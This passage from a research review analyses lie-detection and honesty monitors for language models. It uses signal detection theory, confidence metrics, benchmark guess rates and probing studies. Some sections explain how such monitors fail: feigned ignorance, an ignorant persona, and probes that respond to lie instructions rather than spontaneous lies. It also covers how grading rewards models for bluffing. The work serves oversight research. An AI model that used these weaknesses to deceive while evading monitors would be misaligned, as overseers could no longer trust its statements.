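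For language models there is a more basic difficulty, because meta-d′ assumes a choice between two alternatives. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, respect this by giving models two-way tasks, such as deciding whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. They also found that three models shifted their criterion appropriately when the prompt described one of the answers as risky. A question about a composer's birthplace has no such pair of answers, so there is no type-1 d′ to divide by. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, get around this by calculating both d′ and meta-d′ from the same comparison, the confidence of right answers against the confidence of wrong ones. Cacioli, who had used the ratio in an earlier version of his own paper, argues that this approach forces it towards 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. He now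 uses

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

where H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right and I(correct; confidence) is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. If half of a model's answers are right, and it is highly confident in 90% of those and 10% of the others, the ratio is 0.53.

All type-2 measures compare confidence with the facts, which makes them less suitable for judging honesty. Fleming and Lau mention a person who vividly hallucinates a target and reports it with high confidence. The experimenter records a type-2 false alarm, although the person has described their experience correctly. Confident errors by language models lower type-2 sensitivity in the same way, yet an honesty monitor should not flag them.

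### A monitor with one score

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a monitor measures a single quantity, the internal support for the model's latest assertion. Statements the model believes have a mean support of +2, guesses have a mean of 0, and lies have a mean of −2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Confident errors count as statements the model believes, and confabulations and bluffs count as guesses. The monitor flags any statement whose support falls below a cut-off.

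Believed truths and lies are four standard deviations apart, so a test using only these two groups would give an AUROC of 0.998. A cut-off at −0.33 flags 1% of believed truths and about 95% of lies, but it also flags about 37% of guesses.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, of which 890 are believed truths, 100 are guesses and 10 are lies. The monitor flags about 9 of the believed truths, 37 of the guesses and 9 or 10 of the lies. Only 17% of the roughly 56 flagged statements are lies. If the 100 guesses had been believed truths instead, the share would have been 49%. With 300 guesses and 690 believed truths, it would have been 7%. The monitor is the same in all three cases, so its usefulness depends heavily on how often the model guesses.

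A developer could easily overlook this. The AUROC for lies against all honest statements is 0.99 even with the guesses included, because guesses make up only a tenth of the comparisons. The overall false alarm rate is more informative, since including guesses raises it from 1% to 4.7%, but it doesn't show that four out of five false alarms are guesses.

Moving the cut-off to −2.33 would flag only 1% of guesses but catch only 37% of lies. Roughly five flags would remain, 79% of them on lies. This may suit someone who wants to avoid false accusations, but it misses too many lies to provide assurance that a model isn't lying.

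Under Landy's formula, the more a developer worries about missing a lie, the further the best cut-off moves into the guesses. If a developer considers only believed truths and lies, at 89 to 1, and treats both mistakes as equally bad, the best cut-off is −1.12. If missing a lie is 89 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 0, where the monitor flags half of all guesses.

Tests that look only at behaviour face a similar overlap. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats a model's answer to a simple question as its belief, and counts a contradictory answer to a related but harder question as deceptive. The paper acknowledges that a model that guesses on the harder questions can also score as deceptive.

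### Adding a score for knowledge

A second score for whether the model knows the answer, regardless of what it then says, might help. Type-2 measures assess something close to this. *Statistical decision theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) covers the extension of signal detection to two or more dimensions, which psychologists call general recognition theory.

Suppose the knowledge score has a mean of 2 for items the model knows and 0 for items it doesn't, again with a standard deviation of 1, and that its errors are independent of those in the support score. Lies and believed truths both concern known items. The monitor now flags a statement only if its support score is below −0.33 and its knowledge score is above 1.645, which 5% of unknown items exceed. It still catches about 61% of lies and flags about 2% of guesses. Roughly 45% of the statements it flags are lies.

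The increase from 17% to 45% is an unfair comparison because the new rule also catches fewer lies. A single support score with a stricter cut-off of −1.72 catches the same 61% of lies, and 58% of its flags are lies. The two-score rule does worse because its lenient support cut-off still produces six false alarms on believed truths. The second score helps when the developer chooses the two cut-offs together, as in the fifth row of the table.

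| Rule for flagging a statement | Lies caught | Guesses flagged | Flags per 1,000 statements | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support below −0.33 | 95% | 37% | 56 | 17% |
| Support below −2.33 | 37% | 1% | 5 | 79% |
| Support below −0.33, knowledge above 1.645 | 61% | 2% | 14 | 45% |
| Support below −1.72 | 61% | 4% | 10 | 58% |
| Support below −1.4, knowledge above 1 | 61% | 1% | 8 | 80% |
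| The same two cut-offs, errors correlated at −0.5 | 66% | 4% | 11 | 62% |

Correlated errors remove much of this gain. A correlation of −0.5 means that when a guess looks disbelieved, it also tends to look known, so the two scores tend to be wrong about the same guesses. The share of flags that are lies falls from 80% to 62%. A single score that catches 66% of lies would reach 54%, so the second score's advantage shrinks from 22 percentage points to 8. With the looser cut-offs in the third row, the same correlation lowers the share from 45% to 33%.

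Whether the correlation helps or hurts depends on its sign. If guesses that look disbelieved tended to look unknown, the second score would help more than an independent one. But the opposite correlation, which is harmful, seems more likely if the knowledge score partly measures how strongly the model leans either way. In the extreme case, where the knowledge score is the distance of the support from zero, adding it amounts to using a stricter cut-off on the support.

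The second score also protects only the guesses that the model represents as guesses. A bluff should have a low knowledge score, but a confabulation may score like a known item. If half of the guesses in the example were confabulations of this kind, the rule in the fifth row would drop from 80% to 59%, about what the single score achieved.

### What the example assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that guesses sit exactly halfway between truth and falsehood. This is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, but the best guess at an open question is often probably false, so a monitor that accurately tracked the probability that a statement is true would place such guesses nearer to the lies. If guesses had a mean of −1, the cut-off at −0.33 would flag 75% of them. Ignorance may also have its own axis instead of lying between true and false, which probing experiments would need to test.

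Guesses probably also vary more than the other statements, since some have a little evidence for them and others a little against them. If their standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the lenient cut-off would flag 41% of them instead of 37%, and the strict cut-off would flag 6% instead of 1%. A developer who assumed equal variances would therefore make the largest relative errors at the strict cut-offs chosen for safety.

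The example also assumes that each statement has a correct label. Smith and colleagues point out that it can be unclear how a correctly calibrated falsehood detector should behave. A model may be wrong about an event that happened after its training data ended, and we shouldn't expect a detector to flag the error. Developers can also condition a model to produce a particular false sentence, which may have little to do with what the model believes. The support score would then have no obvious correct value.

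### Monitors that respond to intent

By contrast, a monitor that responds to deceptive intent should score a sincere guess much like an honest answer, because a sincere guess involves no plan to mislead. A cut-off that flags 1% of believed truths should therefore flag about 1% of guesses too. Such a monitor could also catch feigned ignorance. A monitor that responds to support is less likely to detect it, because "I don't know" doesn't give an answer that could have support.

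A lie detector, like other deception probes, may respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a lie detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures pool lies that followed an added instruction with lies the models told spontaneously. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In signal detection terms, the pooled AUROC combined two distributions of lies, one far from the honest answers and the other overlapping them almost completely.

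Intent may also be hard to locate. Al Zami and colleagues consider a model that deceives by switching to an ignorant persona. The persona isn't lying, because it doesn't know the answer, although the model does. A monitor that looked for a plan to deceive might find none.

### Predictions

The model makes several predictions that experiments on language models can check.

1. If a monitor responds to support, its scores for guesses should fall between those for believed truths and those for lies, and it should flag guesses far more often than believed truths. If guesses score like believed truths, the monitor is probably responding to something else, such as intent or the wording of the instructions.
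2. Removing questions the model can't answer from a benchmark should barely change the AUROC but should sharply reduce the false alarm rate. In the example, the AUROC rises from 0.99 to 0.998 while false alarms fall from 4.7% to 1%.
3. Setting the threshold on guesses instead of on known truths should cost a large share of the hits.
4. Adding a knowledge score should reduce flags on bluffs much more than flags on confabulations, and should help little if its errors coincide with those of the support score.
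5. If a model's knowledge is graded, the ROC for known against unknown items should be a smooth curve. Two straight lines would suggest all-or-none states.
6. On feigned and sincere denials in identical words, a monitor of support should have an AUROC near 0.5. A knowledge score like the one in the example would reach 0.92, but would catch only 37% of feigned denials at a 1% false alarm rate.

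## Confidence measurements: how well models track what they know

The monitor in the worked example used a fairly good score for whether the model knew an answer, with an AUROC of 0.92. Researchers can estimate how good such a score would be in practice without reading hidden states. They collect a model's answers, measure its confidence in each, and check how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

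Many evaluations instead report calibration, meaning whether confidence matches the success rate on average. Cacioli uses two invented models to show why this isn't enough. The first is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to find its mistakes. The second is 95% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong, and gets 80% right. It is overconfident on average, but every mistake can be identified by its lower confidence.

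### Four small models

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions and on 3,000 from a second collection, Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), which gave 224,000 answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

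confidence = (1/L) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, the same as for an answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6.

These results are for a temperature of 1. Metacognitive information, which he now uses in place of meta-d′/d′, is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that goes away once the model's confidence is known.

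| Model | Trivia answers right | AUROC, trivia | Metacognitive information, trivia | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On trivia, confidence was about twice as informative in the best of the four models as in the worst. This difference matters for systems that answer only when confident. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raised the Llama base model's success rate from 47.8% to 74.0%, but Gemma's only from 62.7% to 80.1%. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Gemma's score for informativeness ranged from 0.079 in that subject to 0.275 in pop culture. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy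 but hardly changed how informative confidence was, except in the Llama base model.

In signal detection terms, these models' confidence has a sensitivity of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 2 for the invented knowledge score. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Cacioli measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, instead of known from unknown. About a fifth of the answers in Gemma's more confident half were wrong, and these made up more than a quarter of all its mistakes. Some of these mistakes are probably confident errors, which no measure of the model's own confidence can be expected to catch.

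Cacioli also warns that average log-probability measures fluency. When asked where a composer was born, a model may split its probability between "Graz", "Graz, Austria" and "She was born in Graz". All three give the same answer, so the probability of any one of them understates the model's confidence in the fact.

### What the corrections removed

The July 2026 version of Cacioli's paper is the third, and each revision overturned a comparison between models. The first version used the ratio meta-d′/d′, which doesn't suit open questions. Without a choice between two alternatives, meta-d′ and d′ both come from the same table of right and wrong answers by level of confidence, which keeps their ratio near 1. The small differences between models ranked them in almost the same order as the slopes of their ROC curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95. These differences reflected how widely confidence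 varied among right and wrong answers, and were a poor measure of self-knowledge.

The second version replaced the ratio with metacognitive information but still had faulty labels. Its scoring program accepted only exact matches and close spellings, so it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any reply containing a listed answer, which raised agreement with the human labels from 0.76 to 0.86.

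Mistral's measured accuracy then rose by 13.3 points, and its metacognitive information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. This undermined the second version's most striking result, that the models with the lowest accuracy had the most informative confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information had been −1.00 on trivia, and is now −0.80 on trivia and zero on Natural Questions. The old scorer may have made Mistral's confidence look informative because an answer's length affected both its average log-probability and its chance of being marked right.

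The weakness in science and the effect of temperature remained after the scorer was corrected. Metacognitive information also remained linked to the benefit of answering only when confident, and the two measures now rank the four models in the same order. However, two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the labels still contain errors. In a further check of seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer rejected were right, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. The twofold range is probably real, but the exact ranking could change again.

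The same caution applies to other papers. Dai and Wang's study of confidence scales relies on the same ratio, so a higher value on one scale doesn't by itself show better self-knowledge. Park and colleagues fine-tune models to judge their own knowledge, but training could raise type-2 d′ just by changing how readily a model reports high confidence. Their type-2 AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether the training worked.

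A higher AUROC could mean only that training taught the model to recognise hard questions in general. Comparing it with a second model that sees only the questions would show whether this is the case.

### Confidence in words

Many companies don't release token probabilities for their models, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The answers are coarse. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of ratings on a 0 to 100 scale fell on three round numbers.

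Coarse ratings lose information even if the confidence behind them is unchanged. Suppose the confidence behind a model's right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, 1.4 standard deviations apart. The full confidence values give an AUROC of 0.84. If the only ratings available are "low", "medium" and "high", with cut-offs half a standard deviation either side of the midpoint, many right and wrong answers get the same rating and the AUROC falls to 0.80. With only "low" and "high", it falls to 0.76. The change of scale alone therefore lowers the AUROC by 0.08, which is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of Cacioli's models.

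Most users never see a numerical confidence score, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. That wording matches the model's internal confidence if it says "I think" or "possibly" only when its answer would be likely to change if it were asked again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a mismatch in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

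If the model had given any one date a probability of 80%, it would have produced three different dates in three attempts at most about 10% of the time. So it probably spread its probability over many dates, even though it worded each reply as if it knew the answer. This makes a confident error unlikely. It doesn't show that anything in the model represented the spread as ignorance, since each attempt produced only one date and the variation appears only when someone compares them. Repeating the question would also miss a stable confabulation, such as a model that answers "Vienna" for every composer it knows nothing about.

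### How often current models guess

A model that declines to answer also reveals something about its confidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual recall. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as

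incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer fully correctly. "Guess rate" is a plainer name, though the measure also counts confident errors.

The most recent figures differ widely between companies. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. For Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, the published accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) imply a rate of about 57%. Because both published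 figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

A model can have a high guess rate and still make few false statements, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. The table shows both measures. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones, and the last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guess rate | Questions answered wrongly | Share of answers that are wrong |
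|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% | ≈13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | ≈21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | ≈5% | ≈7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | ≈4% |

Fable 5.2 probably has a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer false statements, since it can answer more of the questions correctly. A low guess rate can be just as misleading. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would have correctly answered the questions it declined, so excessive caution and feigned ignorance both look like good behaviour.

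Comparisons over time need care because the set of questions has changed. On an older set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that the October update removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and added new ones. On the new set, the rate for OpenAI's top model rose from 50% to 59% with the next release.

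The term "hallucination rate" also covers different quantities. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% in its first archived version and 2% in a version from later that afternoon. Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for the same model, so OpenAI can't have been counting the same thing. For instance, hallucinations as a share of all answers would be far lower than as a share of only the questions the model failed.

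### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, half of each, using the model's own probabilities. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and err_sort is its error rate at sorting. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and hundreds of wrong ones. If the model sorts 20% of birthday statements wrongly, then close to 40% of the birthdays it produces will be false.

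Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors follow from fitting the training text, even if that text contains no mistakes, and don't require the model to misrepresent anything.

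The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that knows 600 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others would score 600 if it said "I don't know" to the rest, and 640 on average if it guessed.

| Policy on the 400 unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, −1 for each wrong answer |
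|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 640 | 360 | 640 | 280 |
| Always say "I don't know" | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so guessing is better only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who write plausible answers they have little confidence in. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while most major benchmarks keep penalising "I don't know", and that those benchmarks should change their scoring.

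The argument shows what grading rewards, but not that grading caused any particular model's guess rate. Google's recent models suggest that developers have some freedom over guess rates. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October with a guess rate of 11%. But that index already applies the reform on a small scale, since 5% of the score rewards a low guess rate. That part of the score gained Carbon about two points on Opus 5.5, and Carbon led by one point, so Opus would probably have stayed ahead under ordinary grading.

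### Bluffs and confabulations in the same data

In the worked example, a monitor of support with a lenient cut-off became less useful as the model guessed more. If guesses made up 21% of the statements in that example, matching Opus 5.5's share of wrong answers on the benchmark, about 10% of the monitor's flags would be on lies. With guesses at 4%, matching Gemini 4 Argon's share, 28% of the flags would be on lies. Both models probably guess less in ordinary use, because everyday questions are easier than the benchmark's. But the 21% and 4% figures leave out guesses that happened to be right, which also involve no settled belief.

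How a developer should judge those false alarms depends on whether the guesses are bluffs, where the model had a signal that it didn't know, or confabulations, where it had no such signal. Both produce the same unhedged sentence about Vienna, and the 360 wrong answers in the table above earn the same score either way. Pretraining alone could produce confabulations. Rewarding answers over "I don't know" could then add bluffs, by training a model to answer despite a signal that would otherwise have stopped it.

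The guess rate seems to depend on more than gaps in stored knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate as 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. The extra reasoning may retrieve more related material, which in Koriat's account of human memory would strengthen the feeling of knowing even if the material were wrong. It may equally make the model more likely to answer on the same evidence.

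Researchers could separate these explanations by making the model answer every question, as Hampton sometimes made his monkeys take the test. If the answers it would otherwise have withheld are mostly wrong, its refusals match gaps in its knowledge. Researchers could also tell the model that wrong answers will be penalized. If it then declines mainly the questions it used to get wrong, it can detect some of its own ignorance, and some of its earlier guesses may have been bluffs. But it may check for gaps only when the prompt mentions a penalty, in which case the earlier guesses were confabulations. If the penalty changes nothing, the model may have no signal of its ignorance, or one that doesn't affect what it writes.

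## Probing studies: whether ignorance has its own representation

The worked example from signal detection theory placed guesses halfway between believed truths and lies on a single scale of support. If language models represent ignorance that way, a truth probe will always confuse some guesses with lies. If ignorance instead has its own direction in the hidden states, a developer could train a second probe on it and use that probe's output as the knowledge score.

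The two possibilities imply different results for a linear probe, which divides the space of hidden states with one flat boundary. If all statements lay along a line from false to true, with ignorance in the middle, one boundary could separate either end from the rest, but it could not separate the middle from both ends. A linear probe that reliably identifies ignorance must therefore use a direction other than the one from false to true.

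### Places, drugs and words that do not exist

Testing whether ignorance has its own representation requires statements about which a model knows nothing. These are hard to find because the contents of a model's training data are often unknown. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore invented names, such as names for cities that exist in neither the world nor fiction. A model is unlikely to have learned anything about such cities, so statements about them count as "neither" true nor false for that model.

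The researchers generated the names by chaining short runs of letters, usually three letters long, with the frequencies found in real names. They then discarded any names that already existed. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained after a check against a geographical database and a web search. The researchers ran similar checks on invented drugs, diseases and nouns. About half of the statements in each dataset contain a "not".

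| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a "neither" statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

They ran these statements through 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

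### What a two-class probe does with them

Ordinary truth probes can only label statements "true" or "false", so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let three of them leave statements unlabelled. This method uses a separate set of labelled statements to find which scores are typical of each label, with limits set so that at least 90% of ordinary statements have scores that fit their correct label. The probe then labels a new statement only if its score fits exactly one label. If the score fits both labels or none, the researchers count the result as "neither".

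A probe based on the difference between group averages separated true from false statements about cities well at the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B. But it confidently labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false. It also gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city" before the sentence contained any claim. In one case it correctly rated a claim as false at the full stop, then switched to "true", with a score of 0.95, at a question mark later in the text.

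This failure could occur even if ignorance lies on the line between true and false, with guesses centered in the middle but widely spread. In the worked example, guesses score exactly halfway on average, but the same procedure would still confidently label 47% of them because their scores vary. If guesses varied 1.5 times as much as other statements, it would label 63%. Wherever ignorance lies, the failure is a problem for monitoring, because a two-class probe can classify a statement the model knows nothing about as a known falsehood.

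### A probe with three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), adds a third class. It also drops the usual assumption that the last token carries the signal. It works in four steps:

1. Each statement becomes a "bag" of hidden states, one per token, with a single label for the whole bag. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, learns to find bags in which at least one token carries the signal of interest, such as truth.
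2. The highest-scoring tokens from those bags become positive examples, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. A second support vector machine learns to separate the individual tokens under these new labels.
4. The researchers do this three times, for true against the rest, false against the rest, and neither against the rest. A final regression turns the three scores into probabilities, and conformal prediction lets the probe decline.

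They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Three-class probes did substantially better than two-class ones. sAwMIL beat a three-class support vector machine trained only on the last token in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and transferred better to unseen datasets. Asking the models directly was less reliable because they tended to overuse one answer, such as "false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct.

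The probe for "neither" is linear, so its success suggests that statements about invented names differ from the others along a direction separate from the one between true and false, rather than just falling midway between the two.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models. The directions for "true" and "false" had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two directions at right angles. This conclusion is weaker, because each probe separates one group from the other two, so the invented statements tilt both directions. If the three groups were at the corners of an equilateral triangle, true and false would be exact opposites along one side. But the direction to "true" from the average of the other two corners would be at 120 degrees to the corresponding direction for "false". By the usual definition,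 two directions of equal length at that angle have an effective rank of 1.93. The match may be a coincidence, since the published figure is an average, but such an angle doesn't require any asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

### Unfamiliar names or missing knowledge

The main objection to this evidence is that the probe for "neither" may be detecting that a name is unfamiliar to the model, which has probably seen most of the real names in these datasets and none of the invented ones. For the medical statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also removed drugs and diseases that never appear in standard word-frequency lists, which widens this gap in familiarity. Copying the letter patterns of real names makes spelling a poorer clue, but the invented names are still unfamiliar.

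A probe that seems to detect missing knowledge may only detect unfamiliar names. The arithmetic experiments on people's feeling of knowing had the same ambiguity. The difference matters for a monitor because models commonly recognize a name without knowing the fact in question, such as a famous composer's birthplace. A probe for unfamiliar names would miss that gap, and a monitor relying on it could mistake the model's guess for a lie.

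Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are stand-ins and need further validation. They suggest testing facts that emerged after a model's training ended, or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) begins to separate the two readings. It divides "neither" statements into those about well-known fictional things and those about invented ones. A statement about fiction counts as "neither" even if it is correct within its story, because the labels concern the real world. One set of invented names uses the same letter pairs as the fictional names, so the two sets look alike but differ in familiarity. A probe that responded only to unfamiliar names should not classify the statements about fiction as "neither".

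Fiction is still an imperfect test of ignorance, because a model that has read the novel knows the answer the novel gives.

| Statement about | Familiar name? | Answer stored? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented city | No | No |
| A city in a well-known novel | Yes | Yes, for the story |
| The unlearned birthplace of a famous composer | Yes | No |

Neither dataset isolates the third case, which is the most likely to produce a convincing guess. Probes that contrast answerable with unanswerable questions can come closer to isolating it. Wrong answers also provide some evidence. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the hidden states of unsupported guesses form distinct clusters, whereas those of confident errors largely overlap with those of correct answers. This makes a separate representation of ignorance more plausible, although guesses may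 still be most common for names the model barely knows.

### Ignorance as suspended belief

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, interpret the sAwMIL probe's three classes as attitudes. They count the statement as believed if its most probable class is "true", disbelieved if it is "false", and the belief as suspended if it is "neither".

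This definition can count a statement as a belief even when the probe gives it a low probability of being true. If the probabilities are 0.36 for true, 0.33 for neither and 0.31 for false, the model counts as believing the statement. Under the threshold definition, it would count only if the threshold were unusually low.

The term "suspended belief" also implies more than the probe can establish. It normally means that someone has considered a question and found the evidence insufficient. Someone who has never heard of Staakess has no view about where it is. The difference matters if a model then asserts a location without hedging, because a label of "neither" can't show whether the model is bluffing or confabulating.

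Dies and colleagues use the three attitudes to measure how firmly a model holds a belief. Their example is a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

stability(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

where x ranges over all the other statements the model believes or suspends belief about. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply a probe to its hidden states.

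The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the same three subjects. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicine. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When they repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, even after matching for probability.

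The objection about unfamiliar names also applies here. Many of the statements with suspended belief presumably concern invented things, which makes for strange sentences like "Given that Staakess is in Marbate, Oslo is in Norway." If the probe shifts probability to "neither", that counts against the belief about Oslo, even if only the strange name caused the shift. This could lower the stability of every belief, but it matters less when comparing beliefs, because each faces almost the same list of conditions. The results in conversation therefore seem sound, and they show that support alone does not fully measure how settled a model's view is.

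### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

A knowledge score could also come from probes that predict whether an answer is right. But being wrong is different from being uncertain, since a model can be confident and wrong.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared the two kinds of signal on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. One of their measures of uncertainty was semantic entropy. To calculate it, a researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

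H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every sample says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the entropy is 0, although the answer is wrong. Another measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to an answer being true when asked about it. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe on hidden states |
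|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes' large advantage disappears on ordinary questions. On three standard datasets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, while a simple classifier on the model's hidden states reached 0.91 to 0.97. The classifier projects each hidden state to between 2 and 8 dimensions, then checks whether it is closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones.

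Cho and colleagues probed the models' hidden states on prewritten right and wrong answers, and left answers that models write themselves for future work. Their results therefore don't show that a model which says "Sydney" represents that answer as wrong. The probe might also have learned the general style of popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues ruled out simpler explanations, such as answer length, and the probe still worked on paraphrases from unseen questions, with an AUROC of 0.93, but neither check rules out an effect of style.

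The probes' poor transfer to other datasets gives some reason for this suspicion. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, using a direction almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one. Joint training on several datasets raised the transfer scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger, instruction-tuned models, so the datasets seem to share part of the signal. Servedio and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that studies of truth in hidden states often use artificial datasets and therefore generalise poorly to text that models write themselves.

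### The facts or the model's own judgement

Even a probe that transfers well may not be detecting correctness. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness might learn to detect the model's own judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by looking at cases where the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

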